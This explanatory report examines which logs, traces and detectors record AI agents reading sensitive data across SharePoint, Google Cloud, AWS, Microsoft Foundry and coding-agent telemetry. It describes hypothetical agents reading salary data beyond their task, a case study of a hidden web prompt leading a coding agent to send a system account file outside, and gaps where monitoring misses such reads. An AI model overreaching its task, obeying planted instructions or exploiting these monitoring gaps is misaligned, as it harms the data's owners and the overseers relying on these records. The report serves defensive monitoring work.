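How much SharePoint can record depends on when the connector fetches the data. A federated connector requests a file when somebody asks about it, so if a payroll analyst asks an outside assistant about salaries, SharePoint receives a request for the salary spreadsheet and checks the analyst's permission then. A synced connector copies files to the vendor's storage in advance and answers questions from the copy. SharePoint may receive one request for the spreadsheet during the sync, among thousands for other files, and none when employees later ask about its contents.

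Copying also weakens the controls that depend on SharePoint. If HR removes an employee's access to the spreadsheet, the outside tool may keep answering that employee's questions about it until the next sync. The same applies if somebody changes the file's label. Microsoft also says administrators have fewer ways to enforce retention and auditing once a third party has the content. This includes content sent through federated connectors, since the outside service still receives the text and may store it.

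On 18 May 2026, Microsoft compared its Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise by asking each to summarise the same SharePoint file under different conditions. When the user had no access to the file, none of the four could read it. When the file had a label and a data loss prevention policy that blocked Copilot, Copilot refused and the other three read it. The policy was one for Copilot, which makes the result less damning, but it still shows that a company can't assume its Copilot rules will block an outside tool or that a blocked attempt will appear in the log.

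In another test, Microsoft restricted a site to certain groups and asked Claude about a file there as a user outside those groups. Claude reported that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata, such as the title and snippets. A denied request to open a file therefore doesn't prove that the user learned nothing about it, since a title such as "Redundancies, warehouse team" would itself reveal sensitive information.

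Microsoft sells a competing product and chose the test conditions. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. In one test Claude did not decrypt an encrypted file, but in another, where the only stated difference was a policy aimed at Copilot, it showed a preview of one. Whatever the tests show, once an outside vendor has a copy of the salary spreadsheet, only that vendor can record who asks about it. Microsoft recommends that vendors log which files their tools accessed, what they stored and which users started each access, and let customers export those logs. A company considering a synced connector should find out before the first sync whether the vendor does this.

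## Records left by agents on cloud platforms

A company can choose what to log on a cloud platform, unlike in most SaaS applications. But some of the most useful records aren't created until somebody turns on logging for them.

In the hypothetical company, the reporting agent on Google Cloud is the one to watch because it can read the salary table in BigQuery as well as the staff list it needs.

### Administrative logs and data-access logs

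Google Cloud's Admin Activity logs record changes to resources and settings, such as a new table or a new permission. Its Data Access logs record reads of the data itself, such as a query on a salary table. Google always writes the Admin Activity logs, and customers can't disable them, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection*. Data Access logs are off by default for most services, partly because they can be large and expensive to store.

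BigQuery is an exception, since Google keeps its Data Access logs on. For Cloud SQL, Google's managed service for conventional databases, an administrator has to turn them on. Logging individual queries on a PostgreSQL database there also requires the pgAudit extension. If the company kept its salaries in Cloud SQL and nobody had taken these steps, the agent could read the salaries without leaving an audit entry.

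### Google's two streams of evidence

Agent Platform Threat Detection is a service in Security Command Center, Google's central security product. It covers agents deployed to Agent Runtime, Google's managed environment for running customers' agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes two streams of evidence.

One source of records is a watcher process inside the agent's runtime, which collects information about the processes, scripts and libraries that run there. Google's service checks this information for signs of an attack and uses language analysis to look for malicious code in Bash and Python scripts. It reports any incident it identifies as a "finding", Google's term for an alert. Most of its 39 runtime detectors look for evidence that an intruder controls the environment, such as known attack tools or a connection that lets an outsider type commands.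 Three are meant to detect searches for keys or passwords.

The other stream comes from logs. Detectors in a related service, Event Threat Detection, analyse audit logs from BigQuery, Cloud SQL and Google's Identity and Access Management (IAM) permission system, as well as the text output and error messages of the agent's program. These detectors are on by default, but each works only if the logs it needs exist.

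Neither stream can replace the other. If the reporting agent runs a command to search its own container for private keys, it sends no request to a Google service, so only the watcher can detect the search. If the agent's code queries the salary table through the normal BigQuery interface, it runs no suspicious program, so the evidence is in BigQuery's log.

These are the detectors closest to data access:

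| What the agent does | Record the detector needs | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to access BigQuery data behind a service perimeter | BigQuery Data Access logs | Low |
| Copies BigQuery data to a table outside the organisation | BigQuery Data Access logs | High |
| Extracts BigQuery data to a public or outside storage bucket | BigQuery Data Access logs | Low |
| Exports Cloud SQL data to a public or outside storage bucket | Cloud SQL Data Access logs | High |
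| Searches its container for keys or passwords | Watcher process | Not stated |
| Looks up its own roles and permissions | IAM Data Access logs | Low if authorised, High if not |
| Repeatedly attempts changes without permission | Admin Activity logs | Medium |

The BigQuery and Cloud SQL detectors don't cover ordinary reads. They raise a finding only when data leaves the organisation, becomes public or is blocked at a perimeter. If the reporting agent reads the whole salary table with permissions it already has, and the figures stay in its conversation, BigQuery logs the read but these detectors raise no finding.

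The company has to write its own rule to catch that read. Google Cloud made log alerts based on SQL queries generally available on 12 November 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). A security team could use them to search for any read of the salary table by the reporting agent's identity.

Detecting refused reads also requires a custom rule, because the detector for repeated refusals covers attempted changes and uses Admin Activity logs. If an administrator removed the agent's access to the salary table and the agent then tried to read the table fifty times, this detector would probably not trigger.

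The default severities are not entirely consistent. An agent that exports salaries from Cloud SQL to a public bucket triggers a High finding, while the same export from BigQuery triggers a Low one. A team that reviews only High findings would miss the BigQuery export, even though anyone on the internet could read the file.

Google has partly addressed this. Its discovery service scans stored data and estimates how sensitive it is, and Google Cloud adds the results to threat findings. When an agent extracts sensitive BigQuery data, the finding's severity now rises from Low to Medium. The May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* did not include this feature for agents.

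Enrichment also changes the finding's name from "AI Agent Initiated BigQuery Data Extraction" to "AI Agent Initiated Sensitive BigQuery Data Extraction". An alert rule that matches only the original name would miss the findings that involve sensitive data, which matter most.

### Why Google rates a perimeter violation low

With VPC Service Controls, an administrator can draw a perimeter around a group of Google Cloud projects and services. Google then blocks requests that cross the perimeter unless an exception allows them, even if the account has permission to read the data. SecurityBrief New Zealand relays an example from Google in which somebody instructs a data-processing agent to copy a BigQuery dataset to an unauthorised project. A network firewall may allow the copy because the traffic is valid and encrypted, and the permission system may allow it because the account is authorised.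 The perimeter can still stop it because the destination is outside.

By default, that attempt would produce a Low finding. Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* page on the general BigQuery rule makes the same distinction for people and ordinary programs, rating a completed outside copy High and a blocked attempt Low. Google doesn't explain the difference there, but the severity probably reflects the damage, and a blocked request has done none. Innocent mistakes also cause violations, for example when a developer runs a job from a project that nobody has added to the perimeter. Analysts would soon stop reading High findings if every such mistake produced one.

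The default severity of Low seems inadequate for many agents. A blocked copy may be the first sign that an agent is following a planted instruction. The agent may then try another route, which Errico and colleagues list as a risky behaviour. The perimeter detector also doesn't support sensitive-data enrichment, so an attempt to copy the salary table gets the same rating as an attempt to copy a table of test data. The reporting agent's task never requires it to send data across the perimeter, so its owner could reasonably treat every violation by this agent as urgent and leave the default in place for others.

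Security Command Center can also group closely related findings into Correlated Threats issues. In April 2026, Google extended its existing correlation rules to Agent Runtime, according to its *Security Command Center* (2026) release feed. Grouping could draw attention to a blocked copy that follows a search for credentials, but it is less likely to help when a blocked copy is the only finding.

### Limits of the Google service

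The watcher can take up to a minute to start and collect information, and an agent could finish a short task in that time. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the delay recurs with each task or only when Google starts a new copy of the agent's environment. If it happens only with a new copy, it would matter much less for an agent that runs continuously. The delay doesn't affect the detectors that use audit logs, because they don't depend on the watcher.

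The service also discards whatever it doesn't identify as an incident. This protects privacy and saves storage, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later can't find the agent's commands in the service's data and would need the company's own logs.

All of Google's agent-specific detectors were still in preview, the stage before general availability, at the end of October 2026. The service entered preview on 17 November 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes* (2026). Google renamed its AI control-plane rules in March 2026, and after May it removed the word "Suspicious" from the display names of four detectors for token generation. The programming names of those four did not change, so they are safer than display names to use in a company's own rules.

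Event Threat Detection requires the Premium tier of Security Command Center. A company without it still has the audit logs but has to analyse them itself. Google's overview gives no precision or recall for any detector, so a customer can't tell in advance how many false alarms to expect or how many real cases the detectors will miss.

### Agents on Cloud Run and Kubernetes

A developer can also run an ADK agent outside Agent Runtime. Cloud Run is Google's service for running packaged programs (containers), and Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) manages large groups of them. Agent Platform Threat Detection doesn't cover agents on either one, but Google has added related features since April 2026:

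- On 14 April, Google's separate threat detection service for Cloud Run began monitoring worker pools, which run background work.
- On 22 April, Google announced that Security Command Center would reveal unmanaged agents running on Cloud Run and GKE, as SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out new Security Operations agents* (2026) reported.
- On 4 August, Google released detectors for malicious skills on GKE, Cloud Run and its agent platform. A skill is an added capability for an agent, and these detectors look for ones that Google's threat intelligence has identified as malicious.
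- On 12 November, Google put two gateways into preview. One controls traffic to, from and between agents on GKE, at first in two regions. The other monitors outbound traffic from agents on GKE and Cloud Run, including traffic to tools and outside services.

Most of these features help a company find its agents, detect malware or control traffic. They don't extend the agent-specific BigQuery detectors to Cloud Run or GKE.

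The general BigQuery detectors still apply, because they use BigQuery's log wherever the program runs. If the company moved its reporting agent to Cloud Run and the agent copied the salary table to an outside project, the general detector for this should still raise a High finding. Other general detectors cover BigQuery data saved to Google Drive (Low) or to a public BigQuery resource (Medium).

The finding might not show that an agent was responsible. The example finding on Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* page for agents identifies the agent deployed to Agent Runtime, but the example for the general rule identifies only an account, which may be a service account that several programs share. Both examples include the text of the SQL query and the source and destination tables.

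### The salary query as an audit entry

Suppose the reporting agent receives its monthly request to count staff by department. The salary table has a department column, so the agent reads that table instead of the staff list and counts the rows. The count is correct, but the agent's conversation now contains everyone's pay.

BigQuery writes separate log entries for the query and for the table that the query read. Combined and simplified, with invented values, they might contain:

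| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 1 October 2026, 06:00:04 |
| principalSubject | principal://agents…/reasoningEngines/4471 |
| methodName | google.cloud.bigquery.v2.JobService.InsertJob |
| query | SELECT * FROM hr.salaries |
| resourceName | projects/acme/datasets/hr/tables/salaries |
| fields | name, department, salary |
| status | (empty, which means success) |

The principalSubject value identifies the reporting agent, and the list of fields shows that the query read the salary column. This list is more precise than a tag on the whole table. If the agent had requested only the department column, the list would contain only that column, and a monitor could ignore the query even though the table holds salaries.

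The entry doesn't show why the agent ran the query, because it omits the monthly request and the model's earlier steps. It also omits the agent's answer and the rows that BigQuery returned. Leaving out the rows avoids making another copy of the salaries, but it means an investigator can't see the exact figures. If a person started the agent, the entry may identify only the agent's account. The monitor has to look up separately whether "salary" is a sensitive column.

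### The same query as a trace

A trace is a timed record of one run of a program. It consists of spans, each of which describes one operation and gives the ID of the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry is an open standard and supporting software for producing traces and other telemetry in a common format.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define span types and field names for agents. An "invoke_agent" span covers the agent's run, a "chat" span covers one model call, and an "execute_tool" span covers one tool call. Because the names are shared, a monitoring tool can read traces from agents built with different frameworks. As of 2025 the conventions were still under development, and different versions of a framework may use different field names.

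A trace of the reporting agent's run might look like this:

| Span | Time | Selected fields |
|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent staff_report | 06:00:01 to 06:00:09 | gen_ai.agent.name: staff_report |
| chat | 06:00:01 to 06:00:03 | gen_ai.input.messages: "Count staff by department" |
| execute_tool execute_sql | 06:00:03 to 06:00:05 | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments: SELECT * FROM hr.salaries |
| chat | 06:00:05 to 06:00:09 | gen_ai.output.messages: "Finance 14, Sales 31…" |

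An investigator can compare the request with the query and see that counting staff did not require salaries. The trace also shows the order of the steps, so if the agent had read a document with a planted instruction before running the query, that step would appear as an earlier span.

Messages, tool inputs and tool results can contain private data, so the conventions make recording them an optional setting. Without them, the trace shows that the agent called a SQL tool at 06:00:03, but not which table it queried. If tool results are recorded, the trace could contain the entire salary table. Recording the inputs but not the results is a sensible compromise for this agent, although a query can also contain a person's name or salary.

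A trace is also less reliable than an audit log as evidence of access. The agent's framework or its developers' code produces the trace, so it can omit a database call that nobody instrumented. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the sample might leave out the run under investigation. An intruder who used the agent's stolen key from another computer would leave no span in the agent's trace, but BigQuery would still log the query.

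The trace may also not show everything the query read. For example, the agent might query a view (a saved query that can be used like a table) called "staff_overview". The tool call would contain only that name, even if the view took pay data from the salary table. BigQuery's records would show the underlying table.

Cloud providers can fill some gaps by producing spans themselves. In September 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that several of its MCP servers automatically create a span for each tool call. The list included servers for the Spanner database and IAM, but none for BigQuery.

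An agent's trace and BigQuery's audit log are most useful together, but matching them by time alone is risky when the agent runs many similar queries. A developer can label each query with the trace's identifier, and BigQuery includes the label in its audit log. An investigator who finds a query for salary data in the log can then use the label to find the request that led to it.

### Amazon Web Services

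CloudTrail, the main audit log at Amazon Web Services (AWS), records management events, such as changes to settings, by default. Reads of individual files in S3, Amazon's file storage service, are data events, which customers have to turn on and pay for. If the company kept its salary export in S3 and had not turned on data events, an agent could read the file without leaving a CloudTrail entry. A company that moves from BigQuery to AWS could easily overlook this difference.

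With data events on, a CloudTrail entry contains the identity that made the request, the file's name and any error code, so it covers refusals as well as successful reads. It doesn't contain the agent's prompt. CloudTrail also doesn't record each SQL query inside a conventional database that the company runs on AWS, so recording those queries requires the database's own audit log.

GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, has an optional S3 protection feature that analyses data events even if the customer hasn't turned them on in CloudTrail. It can flag unusual reads as well as changes to a bucket's settings, so it could raise an alert when an agent suddenly starts reading payroll files, without waiting for the data to leave the company. One read of a salary file might not look unusual enough to trigger an alert, and an alert alone wouldn't give the company a full list of the files read.

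AWS offers tracing of agent activity in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AgentCore organises this activity into sessions, traces and spans in an OpenTelemetry-compatible format, which customers can view in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. To get detailed spans for the internal steps of their own code, developers have to instrument it. An AgentCore trace could show why an agent opened a file in S3, and CloudTrail could confirm that it did.

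### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's Foundry platform also uses OpenTelemetry for its traces. A customer connects Foundry to Application Insights, a monitoring service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which stores the traces and displays the agent's model and tool calls. As with other OpenTelemetry traces, developers can choose whether to record the content of messages and tool calls.

The data stores again keep separate records. Azure logs administrative changes automatically, but it logs reads of individual files in Azure Storage only after an administrator configures a diagnostic setting. Customers also have to enable the separate auditing feature for Azure's SQL databases. A team could therefore have a detailed Foundry trace of an agent requesting a payroll file, but no record from the storage service that the agent received it.

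## Records left by agents on employees' computers

Someone reading BigQuery's log can identify the reporting agent because it has its own Google Cloud identity. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs under the account of the employee who started it, so its actions can look like the employee's in the laptop's records.

Suppose Ruth Adeyemi, the payroll analyst in the hypothetical company, asks Claude Code to fix a script, format_dates.py, in the folder where she left the export salaries_2026.csv. Claude Code opens the CSV to look at some real dates, although it could have fixed the script without them. The harness and the operating system can each record this read. If Claude Code had reached the file through MCP, a gateway (a service between agents and their tools) could have recorded it too.

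### The harness's own log

Claude Code can send a record of its activity to a company's log system in OpenTelemetry format, but only after somebody turns this on. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it produces an event called tool_result after each completed tool call. For the read of the CSV, a simplified event with invented values might contain:

| Field | Default setting | With tool details on |
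|---|---|---|
| user.email | ruth.adeyemi@acme.example | ruth.adeyemi@acme.example |
| prompt.id | 7e1b… | 7e1b… |
| tool_name | Read | Read |
| success | true | true |
| tool_result_size_bytes | 41300 | 41300 |
| tool_input | (absent) | /payroll/salaries_2026.csv |

By default, the event shows that Claude Code read about 41 kilobytes from a file, but not which file. A monitor must know which file was read to look up its sensitivity, so a security team needs to turn on the tool details. Administrators can do this for all employees through a managed settings file.

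Every event that follows from one request has the same prompt.id, so an investigator can use it to list everything Claude Code did after Ruth asked for the repair. By default, the log records the length of her request but not its text.

A second event, tool_decision, records whether Claude Code allowed the call and where the decision came from. For the CSV, the source would probably be "config", meaning a setting or rule allowed the read without prompting Ruth. If she had clicked "Yes" at a prompt, the source would be "user_temporary" or "user_permanent". Investigators can check this field if somebody later accuses her of approving the read.

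Refused Claude Code tool calls produce a tool_decision event but no tool_result, so a rule that searches only completed calls will miss them. The tool_decision event also contains less detail. With tool details turned on, it includes the full text of a refused shell command, but Anthropic doesn't list a file path among the event's fields for the Read tool. A team that wants to detect refused reads of payroll files would need to test whether the path appears. Claude Code's traces, a beta feature, have a field for the path.

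These events don't include file contents. An optional trace setting also records up to 60 KB of each tool call's input and output, enough to hold a small salary file. Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each session on the laptop. The transcript can help an investigator, but Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default.

When Claude Code connects with a direct API key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, its events contain only an installation identifier and a session identifier, not the user's email address. The company then has to add the employee's identity itself.

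### Hooks

A hook is a command, web request or other action that Claude Code runs automatically at a chosen point, such as before each tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows the data that a hook receives before a shell command runs, including the session, the prompt's identifier, the current folder, the tool's name and the complete command. For a file read, the tool's input should include the path.

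A hook can therefore send the path of Ruth's CSV to a service that checks it against the company's list of sensitive files, while Claude Code waits. The hook can also block the call. The hook's data and the exported events share an identifier for the tool call, so an investigator can match them exactly.

Administrators can install hooks that employees can't turn off. But by default, a tool call goes ahead if the hook fails, so an agent may have accessed a file even if there is no hook record of it.

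### The same read in Codex

Codex produces similar events. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists one for the user's prompt, one for each decision to approve or deny a tool call, and one for the result of each call. As with Claude Code, Codex does not export events by default, and exported events omit the text of prompts unless that setting is changed. Codex also supports hooks.

Of the two agents, only Codex includes a snippet of the tool's output in its result events, so if it ran a command that printed the CSV, the event could contain the first few employees' salaries. A company that uses both agents therefore can't assume the same privacy rules will work for both logs.

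### Gateways on MCP traffic

Claude Code read Ruth's file with a built-in tool, so an MCP gateway would have no record of it. If the file were instead on a shared drive that Claude Code reached through an MCP server, a gateway between them would receive the request. An example in *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of where companies place checks on agents, shows that the request contains the tool's name (such as "read_file"), its arguments (including the file's path) and headers.

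A gateway's main advantage is that it can record requests from Claude Code, Codex and other agents in one format. It also keeps its log off the laptop. However, the requests don't normally include what Ruth asked the agent to do.

When its tracing is on, Claude Code normally adds a trace identifier to MCP requests it sends over the web. If the gateway stores that identifier, an investigator can use it to find the prompt that led to a request in Claude Code's trace, provided the company records prompts.

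### Why the file opening looks like Ruth's own act

An operating system checks whether a user account may open a file. Claude Code runs under Ruth's account, so the system applies her permissions and records her name. A log that records only the account, file and time would have the same entry whether Ruth opened the CSV in a spreadsheet program or Claude Code read it.

The process that opened the file provides better evidence. A process is a running program, and nearly every process has a parent that started it. With simplified names, the records might be:

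| What happened | Account | Process that opened the CSV | Parent processes, nearest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth double-clicks the file | ruth | excel | desktop |
| Ruth prints the file from a terminal | ruth | cat | shell, terminal |
| Claude Code uses its Read tool | ruth | claude | shell, terminal |
| Claude Code prints the file with a command | ruth | cat | shell, claude, shell, terminal |

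The process name identifies the agent in the third row but not in the last, because "cat" is the same program that Ruth used in the second row. A monitor has to follow the chain of parent processes until it finds Claude Code. It needs to record the chain as each process starts, because a short command may have ended before anyone investigates, and operating systems reuse process numbers.

The process chain is good evidence of who chose an action, but it can't always distinguish the agent from the employee. Some coding agents are part of a code editor, so the same process may open a file for the agent and for an employee who clicks on it. Some also let the employee type shell commands directly into the agent's window. In those cases the harness's log is better evidence.

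The operating system's network records can show that Claude Code connected to Anthropic's servers just after it opened the CSV, but Claude Code connects to them after almost every tool call. The connection is encrypted, so the records don't show whether the salaries were sent. They probably were, since the harness sends the output of each tool call to the model.

### AgentSight

A harness's log relies on the harness to report its own actions, while operating-system records don't show the reasons for those actions. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that observes both the actions and the reasons from outside the agent. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs safely inside the kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls files and processes.

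AgentSight works in several steps:

1. It attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses and copies the prompts and responses in readable form, before encryption or after decryption.
2. It records new processes, file openings and network connections in the kernel, and keeps only those that belong to the agent or to processes that descend from it.
3. It links these events to the model's responses. It uses the chain of parent processes, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and matches file names, web addresses or commands in the response with those in the event.
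4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which acts as a security analyst and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

On Ruth's laptop, the first three steps could link her request and the model's choice of "salaries_2026.csv" to the opening of that file. Closeness in time and matching names make a link likely, but two commands that run together could both fit the same response. Zheng and colleagues' claim that these signals "definitively establish" cause and effect is therefore too strong.

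One of the three AgentSight case studies involves sensitive data. A coding agent was told to download and build a software project. The project's instructions sent it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

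This shows the method can work, but Ruth's case is harder because nothing goes to an unfamiliar server and a model might classify reading the CSV as justified by a date-formatting task. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary sessions. Its other two case studies concern an agent stuck in a loop of failed searches and delays among six cooperating agents.

Zheng and colleagues ran three programming tasks with Claude Code, three times each with and without AgentSight. The tasks took an average of 2.9% longer with AgentSight (3.4% for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling). The writing task went from 22.5 to 23.6 seconds, but a model's response time can easily vary by a second, and the paper reports no spread between runs, so the exact percentages mean little. The test also used a Linux server, while a payroll analyst is more likely to have a Windows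 or Mac laptop.

A related system, ActPlane, adds control over agents' actions by using eBPF to enforce rules in the kernel. Kernel events of this kind don't identify the tool call or session, so ActPlane is no better than AgentSight at linking an action to the prompt. When Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, its programs loaded on only one of three kernel versions. A company should therefore test such software on its employees' machines before deploying it.

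### Meaning and breadth

Suppose Claude Code repairs the script and tests it by running "python3 format_dates.py". The script reads the CSV, but Claude Code never opens it directly. The harness's log contains the command and, if prompt logging is on, Ruth's request, but it doesn't list the files the script opened. The operating system's record shows that Python opened salaries_2026.csv and that Claude Code was among Python's parent processes, but not why the file was opened.

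Neither record alone shows whether the model received the salaries, because that depends on what the script printed. The size of the tool's result can help: the model can't have received the whole table in a 40-byte result, but a 41,300-byte result may mean the script printed the file.

Records made close to the model contain more information about why an agent took an action, while records made close to the operating system cover more actions but with less context. Toyoda and colleagues analysed eight monitoring arrangements and partly confirmed their analysis by experiment. They conclude that the arrangement that could observe the most kinds of action had the least information about what those actions meant. Operating-system monitoring also collects events from unrelated programs, which need to be filtered out.

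OpenAI (2026) says it combines endpoint security alerts with Codex logs to monitor its own staff's use of Codex. When an alert flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI agent examines the logs, including the original request, tool calls, approvals and any network blocks. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the agent's analysis is right.

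This order of work suits alerts that start from an unusual process or connection. It would be less likely to catch Ruth's case, because an endpoint tool treats a coding agent opening a file in its own project folder as normal. To catch it, the company would also need a file-based rule that flags any read of a payroll export by a process whose process chain includes Claude Code.

### What endpoint products record, according to their vendors

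According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender for Endpoint, its security product for computers, records process, file and network events in separate tables. The entries identify the process responsible and its parent, which is useful for the last row of the table above. The file table is described as covering file creation, modification and other file-system events, so it may not include every read. Windows itself can log reads, but an administrator has to turn on file auditing and select the folders.

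CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software competes with Defender, says it tracks hundreds of types of security-related event, including process creation, disk access and network connections. Cyberhaven, a data-security vendor, says its software follows data from its origin through later copies and movements. If the software works as described, it could show that Ruth's CSV came from the labelled salary spreadsheet, even though the CSV has no label.

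These statements describe what the products collect, but they don't show that a product can reliably distinguish an agent's read of a file from an employee's. A customer can test this by having an employee and a coding agent open the same harmless file and comparing the records. Process records can also help a company find unregistered agents.

### Employees' privacy

A log of an agent's activity on a laptop also records its user's activity. If a company logs prompt text and an employee asks Claude Code to improve a letter to her doctor, the log would contain that request. Logging tool details could also record the name of a personal file, such as "divorce_costs.xlsx", in a folder that the agent searches. Shell commands can include passwords, and Anthropic warns customers to filter sensitive values from tool details.

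In Europe, the main case on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A Romanian company had monitored an engineer's work messaging account, including messages to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using it personally. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. It also said that reading the content of messages needs a stronger justification than monitoring their flow.

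The case predates AI agents and doesn't settle how a court would treat prompts, but its distinction between flow and content still fits the settings in Claude Code and Codex. Recording that an agent opened salaries_2026.csv at 10:14 is closer to monitoring flow, while recording the text of Ruth's prompt is monitoring content. AgentSight is the most intrusive of the methods here because it copies the whole conversation between agent and model.

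A company can reasonably start by recording tool names, file paths and commands for all employees, but not prompt text. If a read of a payroll file looks suspicious, an investigator with permission can request that session's transcript from the laptop. This keeps most conversations private, but the transcript may have been deleted by then, so the company has to investigate within the 30-day retention period or keep transcripts longer. The company might also record prompts for employees who handle payroll every day, but it should tell them beforehand and limit who can read the log.

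## Tracing an access to an agent, a person and earlier steps

When Claude Code opened the CSV on Ruth Adeyemi's laptop, the operating system recorded Ruth's account, and a monitor had to follow the chain of parent processes to find the agent. Cloud and SaaS data stores also record the account that made a request, which may belong to the person who asked, the agent, a group of programs or somebody who wasn't working that day. An investigator has to find out which agent read the data, who asked it to, and what it had done beforehand.

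### Whose account the agent uses

In Microsoft's version of delegated access, the user signs in, and the agent checks the user's access token and then obtains another token for the next service. If Sam Reed asks an HR assistant about parental leave and the assistant opens a salary spreadsheet, the log records the access under Sam's name. Unless the entry also includes the agent's application ID, it looks as if Sam opened the spreadsheet directly.

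An agent with its own identity is easy to find in the log, as the reporting agent is in BigQuery's log. The log doesn't show who made the request, and only the agent's own records can supply that name. Nobody requests the monthly staff count, so the person to ask about it is the agent's owner.

Some companies let several agents use one service account so that administrators don't have to manage a key for each. The log then doesn't show which agent acted or who made the request.

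Some low-code platforms also let a builder connect an agent to a data source with the builder's own sign-in. Suppose Priya Nair built the HR assistant this way. Every file it opens, for any employee, appears in the log under Priya's name. This is the most misleading arrangement because the log shows a real person's name, but the wrong one. It also weakens the permission check. SharePoint checks Priya's permissions, so an employee could get an answer from a file that only she is allowed to read.

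| How the agent holds access | Name in the data store's log | What an investigator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | The requester | The agent's application ID, if the log omits it |
| Its own identity | The agent | The requester, from the agent's records |
| Shared service account | The shared account | The agent and the requester |
| Builder's credentials | The builder | The agent and the requester |

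### Agent and user in one token

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. An agent identity is a special kind of service principal, which is Entra's term for a program's account. It has no password or key of its own, and a parent object called a blueprint obtains tokens for it.

Each token consists of named fields, called claims. Microsoft documents three ways for an agent to use its identity, and the main claims differ in each:

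| How the agent acts | oid (whose access it is) | azp or appid (who is acting) | idtyp (type of account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a signed-in person | The person | The agent | user |
| On its own | The agent | The agent | app |
| Through a user account made for the agent | The agent's user account | The agent | user |

For delegated access, this solves the problem with Sam's entry, as long as the data store logs both claims. When an agent acts on its own, its token does not identify a requester, even if an employee's question triggered the agent.

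The user account in the last row exists for agents that need to appear as a user. Its type is "user", so a monitor that treats every "user" as human would wrongly attribute the agent's activity to a person. Another claim, xms_sub_fct, contains the value 13 for these accounts, and a monitor can use it to distinguish them from human users.

An extension to OAuth, the open standard behind many access tokens, lets a token identify both a user and the program acting for that user. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. The token can hold the user in a claim called "sub" and the program in one called "act". If the program passes the work to a second one, the second becomes the current actor, and the first moves to a nested claim inside "act". A single token could identify Ruth, the reporting agent and Claude Code. Microsoft documents claims for the acting agent and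 its parent application, but none for an earlier agent in the chain. The OAuth extension was not designed specifically for AI agents, and the history is complete only if every service that exchanges the token preserves it.

### Agents that Entra does not recognise as agents

Even when a token carries the right claims, the logs may not show that an agent acted. According to Microsoft's list of known limitations, Entra's audit logs by default show an agent identity as a service principal and an agent's user account as a user, with nothing to mark either as an agent. The same applies to activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft 365 data. In one guide, Microsoft says that Agent ID makes attribution straightforward because audit and sign-in logs tie actions to a specific agent, but an investigator must match the identifier in the audit or activity logs with the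 sign-in logs to learn that it belongs to an agent.

Many existing agents have no Agent ID. Copilot Studio began creating these identities automatically for new agents on 18 March 2026. Agents built before that date, before a company opted in, or after it opted out may still use ordinary service principals, in which case Entra treats them as standard applications. A security team can still find them by the tags that Copilot Studio attaches to their accounts, including "AgentCreatedBy:CopilotStudio".

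As of June 2026, a company could not convert such an agent in place and had to build a new one, then reconnect its data sources and channels by hand. Microsoft advised against doing this for heavily used agents until it offers an automated method, so the busiest older agents may be the last to get an identity that marks them as agents. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* promises an automatic migration that will keep each agent's identifier, but gives no date. It also says that agents from Agent Builder, a separate tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, have no Agent ID.

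Even a new Copilot Studio agent may not present its identity to the data source. Microsoft says the agent uses its Agent ID token from end to end only in the Teams channel. In other channels, it calls connectors through an older sign-in method. If employees reach the HR assistant through a web page, a security team should check which account appears in the data source's log before writing a rule that relies on the Agent ID.

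### From Ruth's laptop to the salary table

Suppose Ruth asks Claude Code to check that her repaired script lists every employee. The company's reporting agent is available as an MCP tool, so Claude Code calls it to get the number of staff. The reporting agent queries the salary table in BigQuery, as it did for its monthly count.

Employees sign in through Entra, and Claude Code sends an Entra token with its request. The reporting agent runs on Google Cloud and uses its own identity there. With invented values, the request could leave these records:

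| Record | Time | User | Agent | Trace identifier | Token identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra's sign-in log | 09:02:11 | Ruth | Claude Code | (absent) | q7Xk… |
| Claude Code's trace | 10:31:04 | Ruth | Claude Code | 4bf9… | (absent) |
| Reporting agent's request log | 10:31:05 | Ruth | Claude Code | 4bf9… | q7Xk… |
| BigQuery's audit log | 10:31:09 | (absent) | Reporting agent | 4bf9… | (absent) |

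An investigator who starts from the read of the salary table can work backwards:

1. BigQuery's entry identifies the reporting agent but not Ruth. The query has a label with the trace identifier 4bf9….
2. The reporting agent's request log contains the same identifier, along with Ruth's user ID, Claude Code's application ID and the token identifier q7Xk….
3. Entra's sign-in log shows that Entra issued this token to Claude Code for Ruth.
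4. Claude Code's trace contains 4bf9… too, and leads to Ruth's prompt if the company records prompts.

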